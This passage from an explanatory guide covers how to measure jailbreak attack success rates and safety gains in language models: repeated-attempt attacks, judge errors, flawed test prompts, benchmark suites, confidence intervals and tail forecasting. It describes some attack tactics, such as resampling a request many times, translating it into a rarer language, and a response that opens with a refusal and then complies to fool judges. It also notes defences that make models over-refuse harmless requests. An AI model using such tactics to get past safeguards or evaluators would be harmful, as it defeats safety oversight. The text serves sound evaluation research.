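| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 23.3 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

The same defence could accurately be reported as halving ASR, lowering it by about a quarter, or making almost no difference. In every row, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 50. That increase is useful if the service blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests, but nearly useless if an attacker can run the model privately and keep trying.

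Real requests don't all have the same chance of success, so two defences with the same ASR for one attempt can have different ASRs after many. Suppose again that each request has a 2% chance of success per attempt without a defence. One defence halves that chance for every request, while another blocks half of the requests completely and leaves the rest at 2%. Both have an ASR of 1% for a single attempt, but after 100 attempts the first has an ASR of 63% and the second 43%. The second defence's ASR never exceeds 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

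*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where a is one of the curve's two parameters. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of attempts roughly halves this share. With a fixed chance of 2% for every request, going from 100 attempts to 400 would reduce it from 13% to 0.03%. The simple formula, which assumes a fixed chance, can therefore badly overstate what a persistent attacker achieves, and a team that needs the ASR for many attempts should measure it rather than calculate it from the ASR for one attempt.

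### Errors by the judge

Human judges are too slow and expensive for most tests, so researchers usually use a program instead. Early programs searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counted any response without one as a successful attack. Most current judges are language models, some trained for the task and others only given grading instructions.

A judge is a detector of harmful responses, so it has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR). If α is the true share of attacks that succeed, Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one attempt per request,

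expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term counts real successes that the judge notices, and the second counts safe responses that it wrongly flags.

Suppose that 10% of attacks on a model actually succeed and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.10. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. A team then trains the model to decline in one clear sentence instead of discussing the topic at length first. Attacks still succeed 10% of the time, but the new refusals are easier to recognise as safe, so the judge mislabels fewer of them and its FPR falls to 0.02. The expected ASR is now 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108. The team would report that its method lowered ASR from 18% to about 11%, although the model gives harmful answers as often as before.

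The error rates in this example are realistic. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. The last column of the table applies the formula to the paper's figures, assuming a true success rate of 10%.

| Judge | FPR | TPR | Expected ASR if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 64.2% | 90.9% | 67% |
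| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 87.3% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 89.1% | 21% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 11.6% | 94.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 10.0% | 90.9% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 39.1% | 12% |

Llama Guard's estimate is the closest to the true attack success rate (ASR) here, but only because the failed attacks it counts as successes nearly offset the successes it misses. It misses most successful attacks, and if the true ASR were 50%, its expected estimate would be about 24%.

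An error that stays the same does less damage to a comparison. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR with and without the defence, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

measured gain = (TPR − FPR) × true gain.

A judge's errors can make a defence's gain look smaller than it is. *SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defence for language models that take audio input, and concludes that its improvement is, if anything, underestimated. People checked 500 of its judge's decisions. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe and missed three of the 186 that they considered unsafe, so its FPR was about 14% and its TPR about 98%. At those rates, a true drop of 20 points in attack success rate would show up as about 17. The paper's conclusion follows only if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence. They may not be, because the false alarms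 came from responses that mentioned a sensitive topic without giving harmful content, and a defence may well change how often a model does that.

A comparison can also be biased when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of responses correctly on both. But its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one system and about 76% and 16% on the other, so the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46.

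In one study of attacks on two Claude models from Anthropic, which model looked safer depended on the judge. A judge that followed fixed rules gave ASRs of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Recent checks of judges have found large errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful, so it would overstate ASR by about a sixth. Three general language models with grading instructions caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The one that caught 6% would report less than a tenth of the true ASR. The paper also found that adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful response reversed these three judges' verdicts in 39% to 88%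 of cases. A defence that taught a model to open with a refusal and then comply could therefore get a much lower ASR from these judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them hardly better than chance. On responses from one Llama model, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it contained few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The same judges would do better on a full set of responses. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave a label that differed from the human one.

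The study also found that a judge's false alarms can inflate ASR when an attack makes many attempts. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, 100 attempts give an ASR of 63%. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest once the team allowed for false alarms.

The team made that correction by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the earlier example of the model that learned to decline clearly, this gives 9% both before and after training, so the false gain disappears. The result is slightly below the true 10% because the correction ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. Solving the formula for α takes account of both kinds of error:

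α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 10% for both 18% and 10.8% when each is used with its matching error rates. Either correction requires human labels for a sample of responses from the defended system and another from the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack, which they say researchers rarely do.

### What counts as success

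A judge can only be accurate relative to some definition of a harmful response, and researchers use different ones. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, count only useful information. Their score for a response is

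score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that agrees enthusiastically but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

One paper reported an ASR of 43% against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into a less common language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 higher on average than people did, and it ranked 17 attacks in an order closer to the reverse of the human ranking. The StrongREJECT judge scored responses only 0.01 higher on average than people did.

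A developer who wants to know whether safety training holds may count every willing answer, because a more capable model might give a useful one. Someone estimating present harm needs to know whether the answer would help anyone. These two ASRs measure different quantities, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other.

### Harmless prompts in the test

Chouldechova and colleagues also read the 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate large AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how adult website subscriptions work. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

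The study reported an ASR of over 0.80 for political activities on two OpenAI models, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy and that complying with two others clearly wouldn't. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it. A model that replies "yes, tell me more about your campaign" hasn't produced any campaign material.

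These are the same 160 requests that produced an ASR of 0.83 after 50 attempts. Because repetition and elaborate attacks were tested on the same requests, that figure is still good evidence that repetition can work about as well as elaborate attacks, but it is poor evidence that Llama 2 7B Chat gives harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests in general.

Other test sets have had similar faults. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, were for bomb-making instructions, so the set was less varied than its size suggested. Another set included the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms. A third included a question about getting high from cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answered it readily.

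Harmless requests in a test set can make a defence appear to improve safety when it does not. Suppose that 30 of 100 test requests are harmless and that a model answers all of them, along with ten of the 70 harmful ones. If the judge counts every answer as a success, the model's ASR is 40%. A defence that makes the model refuse 20 of the harmless requests reduces ASR to 20%, but the model still answers the same ten harmful requests and is less useful because it over-refuses.

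Breaking ASR down by type of harm adds another problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for crime because the requests about adult content were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues think such a comparison makes sense if the requests are a fair sample of what users send, since it then shows which kind of harmful answer the system gives more readily in use.

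### The standard suites

Three benchmarks from 2024 tried to make ASRs comparable by fixing some of these choices.

| Suite | Goals | What else it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images | One response per attack prompt, generated without randomness; a maximum length of 512 tokens; a trained judge; separate behaviours for development and testing |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests that leading models refused and that have checkable answers | A judge that scores how useful the response is |
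| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics | The threat model, the standing instructions to the model, the judge and a public archive of attack prompts |

HarmBench addressed inconsistent testing of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine test procedures in earlier papers, so readers couldn't tell which attack was strongest. They also tested judges on unusual cases, such as responses that refuse at first and then comply, and found that many earlier judges failed on them. For the 100 behaviours that ask for copyrighted text, a program checks whether the response contains the text, so no judge has to decide what is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for complementing broad safety tests with more work on narrow, clearly measurable problems.

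The harmless behaviours in JailbreakBench show whether a defence also refuses legitimate requests on the same topics. Chao and colleagues did not specify a fixed set of attacks, because they expected a proper test to use adaptive attacks, which differ between defences. A low ASR under fixed attacks can be very weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and found ASRs above 90% for most of them. Most of the 12 had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations.

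A shared suite doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even when the attacks are strong. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two teams can use the same requests, settings and judge and still get misleading results if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. A judge's error rate can vary a lot. The HarmBench judge's average score was within 0.02 of the human average in tests by Souly and colleagues, but it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the safe responses collected for JailbreakBench.

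Researchers were still using these suites in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark that is especially valuable for developing attacks and defences together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took its requests from HarmBench and used the StrongREJECT judge to select responses for labelling, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* used labelled responses from HarmBench. The requests have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on them, deliberately or not. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning a defence on its test behaviours, but an outsider usually can't check what a company has trained on. If a new model has a lower ASR than an older one on these requests, testing both models on new requests would help show whether the improvement extends beyond the public ones.

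## The size of a gain and how certain it is

A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. In a fair comparison, the baseline gets the same model, training data and computing power as the method, and the team puts as much effort into choosing the baseline's settings as the method's. Teams tend to work harder on their own method than on the baseline. Readers will probably find this difference in effort hardest to check, because papers usually name the model and the data but often don't say how many settings the team tried for each system.

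In adversarial training, for example, researchers had published a series of variants with higher reported robust accuracy than the original method. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that training for too long makes a model less robust on new images. When they stopped the original method's training early, it matched the gains of almost all the recent variants. A team should choose the stopping point, like any other setting, on images outside the final test.

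Compute matters in the same way for language models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. If a safety method makes the model check each answer three times, the baseline should get the same amount of compute, used in a simple way such as a majority vote over several answers. The repeated, unaltered requests in the previous section were such a baseline.

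A gain over a fair baseline still doesn't show which part of a method produced it. For that, researchers use an ablation, in which they remove one part at a time and run the test again. Suppose the mushroom team's new detector has three new parts:

| Version of the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.88 |
| Full method | 0.93 |
| Without retraining the classifier | 0.92 |
| Without example anomalies in training | 0.89 |
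| Without the new scoring formula | 0.93 |

The example anomalies account for most of the gain, and the scoring formula seems to add nothing. But if two parts have the same effect, removing either one alone won't reduce the gain, so the team should also try removing both. An ablation can also reveal a harmful part, such as the thermometer encoding described earlier, which made adversarial training less effective.

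### Four ways to state the size

The same gain can look large or small depending on the scale. The table treats three changes in robust accuracy in four ways.

| Change in accuracy | Difference in points | Cut in errors | Odds ratio | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1.0 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| 50% to 60% | 10.0 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 90% | 10.1 | 1.00 |

The difference in points converts directly into counts, so a gain of 10 points means 10 fewer errors per 100 attacked images. Near 100%, a large improvement can look negligible, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% is only 0.9 points even though it removes nine in ten errors.

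The percentage cut in errors shows the relative improvement, but not how common the errors were. A 90% cut could take the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, or from one in a million to one in ten million. The percentage is also unstable when it is based on only a few errors.

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds with the method by the odds without it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares models by both the odds ratio and the plain difference. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy multiplies the odds by 1.5. A researcher who counts errors instead gets 1/1.5, because the odds ratio treats successes and failures symmetrically. Readers easily mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of accuracies, though, which is only 1.2 in this example. In the first row the odds double, but the model still gets 98 images in 100 wrong.

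Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend thinking about reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. A gain in nines contains the same information as the cut in errors, but on a scale where successive gains add up. Each extra nine means ten times fewer failures.

They argue that this scale suits existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because no level of such risk is low enough to stop at. If a catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. They call that assumption simplistic, and it fits an attacker poorly, since an attacker can find the one input in 10,000 that fails and use it every time. Nines also give a mildly rude answer and a working weapon design the same weight, unless the team measures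 severe failures separately.

Nines don't suit AUROC, because it isn't a success rate in use. A rise from 0.88 to 0.93 cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 42%, from 12% to 7%, but the number of false alarms might fall by much more or much less. For success rates, the simplest solution is to publish the numbers of failures and trials for both systems, so readers can compute whichever measure they need.

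### Twelve failures against five

Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 12 of 200 test prompts, and to 5 of 200 after a team applies its method. The failure rate has fallen by 3.5 percentage points, from 6% to 2.5%. That is a 58% cut in failures, which looks impressive.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the team repeated the test with fresh prompts. For a failure rate p on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a difference between two separately measured rates, it is

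√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.025 × 0.975/200) = 0.020.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, which here gives a range of −0.4 to 7.4 points. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. This interval includes zero, so the test hasn't established a gain. It also hasn't shown that the method is useless, since a true gain of 7 points would fit the data.

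The test was too small for the job. The number of items needed to detect a true difference δ is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. For rates of 6% and 2.5%, each system needs about 520 prompts. With 200, a real gain of this size would go undetected more than half the time.

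If both systems answered the same 200 prompts, the team can do better by comparing them prompt by prompt. The total counts don't determine the result of this paired comparison:

| Which prompts fail | Failures the method fixed | Failures it introduced | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 remaining failures are all among the original 12 | 7 | 0 | 1.0 to 6.0 points |
| Only 1 of the 5 is among the original 12 | 11 | 4 | −0.3 to 7.3 points |

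In the first row, seven prompts changed and all seven improved. If the method made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all seven going the same way would be 1 in 64. So the same 12 and 5 can be fairly good evidence of a gain when the team keeps the result for each prompt.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these methods together for language models. At the time, most reports put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and uses them to estimate how the model would do on the whole set, which is usually what a safety claim is about.

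*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a team tests a method on 200 prompts, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty to the claim that the method helps on similar prompts, but not to the claim that it helps on those 200.

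Language models also vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the model answers each of n questions K times. The variance of the average score is then

(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove randomness in the answers, because that changes the model being tested and can make its answers to each question always right or always wrong, which increases the variation between questions.

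Miller also recommends paired comparisons, since two models usually do badly on the same questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. That calculation uses V = 1/9, but the spread and the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes give V = 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. Many safety tests have far fewer questions than either figure. With V = 1/12 and 198 questions answered once each, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Ten answers per question lower that threshold to about 7 points.

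#### Related items

Prompts that reword the same request are not independent evidence. If a test has 200 prompts made from 20 requests, each phrased in ten ways, and the model treats all ten phrasings alike, the test really has 20 items. The true standard error is then √10, or about 3.2, times the one from the simple formula. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for every pair of prompts from the same request. The term is positive when the two prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

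The correction can be large. Miller computed it for three tests of Anthropic models:

| Test | How the questions are related | Clustered standard error relative to the simple one |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions about one passage | 3.05 times |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H | Several questions about one passage | 1.10 times |

Harmful prompts often come without group labels. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* therefore groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On tests of adversarial robustness, their model reduced the average error of the estimates by 4% to 73%. A team whose prompts are related usually gains more from finding new requests than from rephrasing existing ones.

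#### Training seeds

When a method retrains the model, the result also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so the team has to repeat the training with different seeds.

Suppose a team trains five models with each method and measures their robust accuracy:

| | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
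| Baseline | 48.6, 49.4, 50.1, 50.7, 51.2 | 50.0 |
| New method | 49.6, 50.3, 50.8, 51.9, 52.4 | 51.0 |

The average gain is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 2.6. A team that trained only one model per method could have measured anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.8. The sample size for this interval is five training runs per method, regardless of how many images each model classifies. Some teams can't afford more than about five runs, and for the largest language models even two may be too expensive. If a team trains only one model per method, its claim covers only those particular models, and the team should say so in the paper.

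#### AUROC and other metrics that are not averages

AUROC compares pairs of inputs, so the formula for a failure rate doesn't apply. The usual method is the DeLong test, published in 1988. It gives each anomaly the share of normal inputs that it outscores, and each normal input the share of anomalies that outscore it. Both lists average to the AUROC, and the squared standard error is

variance of the anomalies' shares / number of anomalies + variance of the normal inputs' shares / number of normal inputs.

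In the nine mushroom photographs from the section on AUROC, the four unknown species outscore 60%, 80%, 100% and 100% of the known ones. The five known species are outscored by 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 50% of the unknown ones. The formula gives 0.0367/4 + 0.05/5 = 0.0192, so the standard error is about 0.14. The interval around the AUROC of 0.85 then runs from 0.58 to 1.12. No AUROC can exceed 1, so nine photographs are clearly too few. With 100 times as many photographs and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.014. To compare two detectors on the same photographs, the test uses the difference between the two detectors' shares for each photograph.

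For metrics whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as FPR95, researchers often use the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If items are related, researchers should draw whole groups of related items instead of single items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

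### Small tests and zero failures

The intervals in Miller's paper rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept such intervals for tests with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

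The problem is worst when failures are rare, as they should be in a safe system. The table gives 95% intervals for the failure rate from several methods.

| Method | 5 failures in 200 | 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.3% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0.5% to 5.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8% to 5.7% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0% to 1.2% |

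When a sample contains no failures, it has no variation, so the CLT and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single rate. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary, though its coverage is guaranteed.

Seeing no failures in a few hundred trials is weak evidence that failures are very rare. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate of about 1% is therefore still just plausible, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support a reliability of about 99%, showing 99.9% takes about 3,000, and each additional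 nine takes ten times as many.

Zero failures are also weak evidence of a gain when the baseline rarely fails. Suppose the baseline fails on 3 of 300 prompts and the new method fails on none of the same prompts. If the two methods were equally safe, each of the 3 differences would be equally likely to favor either method, so all 3 would favor the same one a quarter of the time.

For comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods, partly because they give the probability that one system is better. If we treat the 12 and 5 failures as separate samples and assume all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, that probability is roughly 95%. This is consistent with the interval that included zero, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side and so excludes zero only when the probability of improvement is above about 97.5%. A developer choosing between two cheap defences might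 reasonably act on 95%, but a paper that claims to have established a gain should have stronger evidence, especially if the team tried several methods before this one.

### Guidance since 2025

More recent work has concentrated on expensive tests with few tasks and several layers, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from UK AISI, uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate each task's success rate together with the pattern across tasks. If a task has only two attempts, the model also uses results from similar tasks, so two failures don't lead to an estimate of exactly zero. The framework is meant for small datasets, including those with fewer than 20 data points.

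UK AISI's *HiBayES* post criticises the common practice of averaging scores and then running a simple significance test, because this discards the variation within each layer. When the post compared two language models using both this method and a hierarchical model, it found similar differences between them. The main advantage of the hierarchical model in that comparison was a better account of the uncertainty. A hierarchical model also adds assumptions about how tasks resemble each other, which matter most when data are scarce.

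UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool for allocating a limited number of trials. It continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in a test with 200 items and ten attempts at each. The tool stops less readily with weak models, where rare successes matter most. A team that uses such a tool should fix the stopping rule in advance and base it on precision. Checking the score after every batch and stopping as soon as the new method is ahead would produce false gains far more than 5% of the time.

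Statisticians still disagree about whether to use Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package built on conventional confidence intervals, but agrees that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies. The table's Wilson and Bayesian rows show that the choice hardly matters for a single failure rate. Either method is much better than reporting no uncertainty. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that this omission is still common in tests that label outputs as harmful or harmless.

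None of these methods corrects a biased measurement, such as one from a judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that intervals and significance tests address sampling variation, not whether the score measures the right thing.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Some failures are so severe that even a rate of one in a million matters. A service with a million requests a day would have such a failure about once a day, but an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. Comparing systems is just as hard, because a team would need on the order of 100,000 trials of each system to confirm that a method reduces a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

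In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. This gives more information per prompt than an ordinary test, which records only whether the model's answer was harmful. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they study how those probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

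The method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, with log(−log Q(n)) plotted against log n. Q(n) is the probability exceeded by only one prompt in n. The line slopes downward, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same factor. This relationship follows, under fairly general conditions, from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The table shows an invented case where the factor is one half.

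| Prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | How the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| Worst in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A team that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures in this case, and so would have no warning of what happens at a million prompts. Sampling answers also can't measure a chance of 1 in 100 million, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's calculations.

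They tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse error for safety, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

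The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may matter little because the probabilities were very small.

A single harmful sentence also covers only one of the many wordings a model can use to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

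The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same source as prompts in the test. Real attackers adapt to what works, and users find new applications, so actual failures could be more common than forecast. The team also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Another approach is to search for failures directly, as adversarial attacks do. A search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and it can miss failures outside the area searched.

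So far, tail forecasts are useful for measuring a gain only when it is very large. A team could forecast the worst cases with and without its method, but if each forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison can't establish that the method halved the risk. The comparison could still help identify a method that lowers the average failure rate but leaves the most dangerous prompts as effective as before.

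## Telling a safety gain from a change in general capability

Statistics can show that a rise in a safety metric is real, but not what caused it. A method that improves a model's general capability will usually also raise its scores on some safety tests, and the method's developers may then report that capability gain as a safety gain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the difference with a chart that plots three models by general capabilities and a safety metric. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric but has the same general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both. They call C's extra capability a "capabilities externality", meaning a side effect of work aimed at safety.

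B differs from A only in the property the researchers wanted to improve. C is more capable than A, which can help or harm safety, so C may be safer or less safe overall, and the safety metric can't show which. The researchers therefore count only B as a clear gain.

They also plotted image classifiers' anomaly detection performance against their accuracy on ImageNet. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better. One method raised both scores, but detection improved no more than the higher accuracy would predict. The plot also shows that detection can improve without much change in accuracy, so gains like B's are possible.

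*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports the same pattern for images of classes that were not in a classifier's training data. The classifiers that did best on familiar classes were generally also the best at detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Subtracting what capability explains

If ordinary models follow a clear trend, a researcher can subtract it. Suppose that many mushroom classifiers without any special method follow the line

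AUROC = 0.60 + 0.004 × accuracy,

with accuracy in per cent. The three models might then look like this:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC expected from accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| C | 80% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

A paper that reported only AUROC would show the same gain of 0.05 for B and C. After the correction, C's gain is 0.01, because an ordinary classifier with 80% accuracy would reach an AUROC of 0.92.

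Running the larger classifier with the old detector, as in the first section, gave the same 0.01. That experiment is better evidence when a team can run it, because it tests the team's own system instead of relying on a trend among other models. The trend line is mainly useful to readers who have only the published scores. Models also scatter around the line, so if ordinary classifiers typically lie 0.015 above or below it, a model 0.01 above it is not unusual.

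Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, apply this correction to image classifiers that face photographs collected differently from their training data. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β gives the value of acc₂ that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have. In their example, one model gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, and another gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points between the tests and the first loses only 5, so they would call the first more robust.

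The function β, which predicts accuracy on new photographs from standard accuracy, is fitted to 78 ordinary models. The fit is a straight line after each accuracy p is converted to its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. For average accuracy across several sets of new photographs, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a slope of 0.76, an intercept of −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99. On that line, a standard accuracy of 70% predicts about 30% on the new photographs, and 80% predicts about 39%. A method that raised standard accuracy from 70% to 80% and accuracy on the new photographs from 30% to 40% would therefore have an effective robustness of less than one point.

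Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness had little or no effect on accuracy on natural photographs once they controlled for standard accuracy. The main exception was training on much more data, and even that didn't always help. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 classes of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, meaning it scored 2.1 points higher than its standard accuracy predicted. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.23 points lower than predicted.

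#### When there is no straight trend

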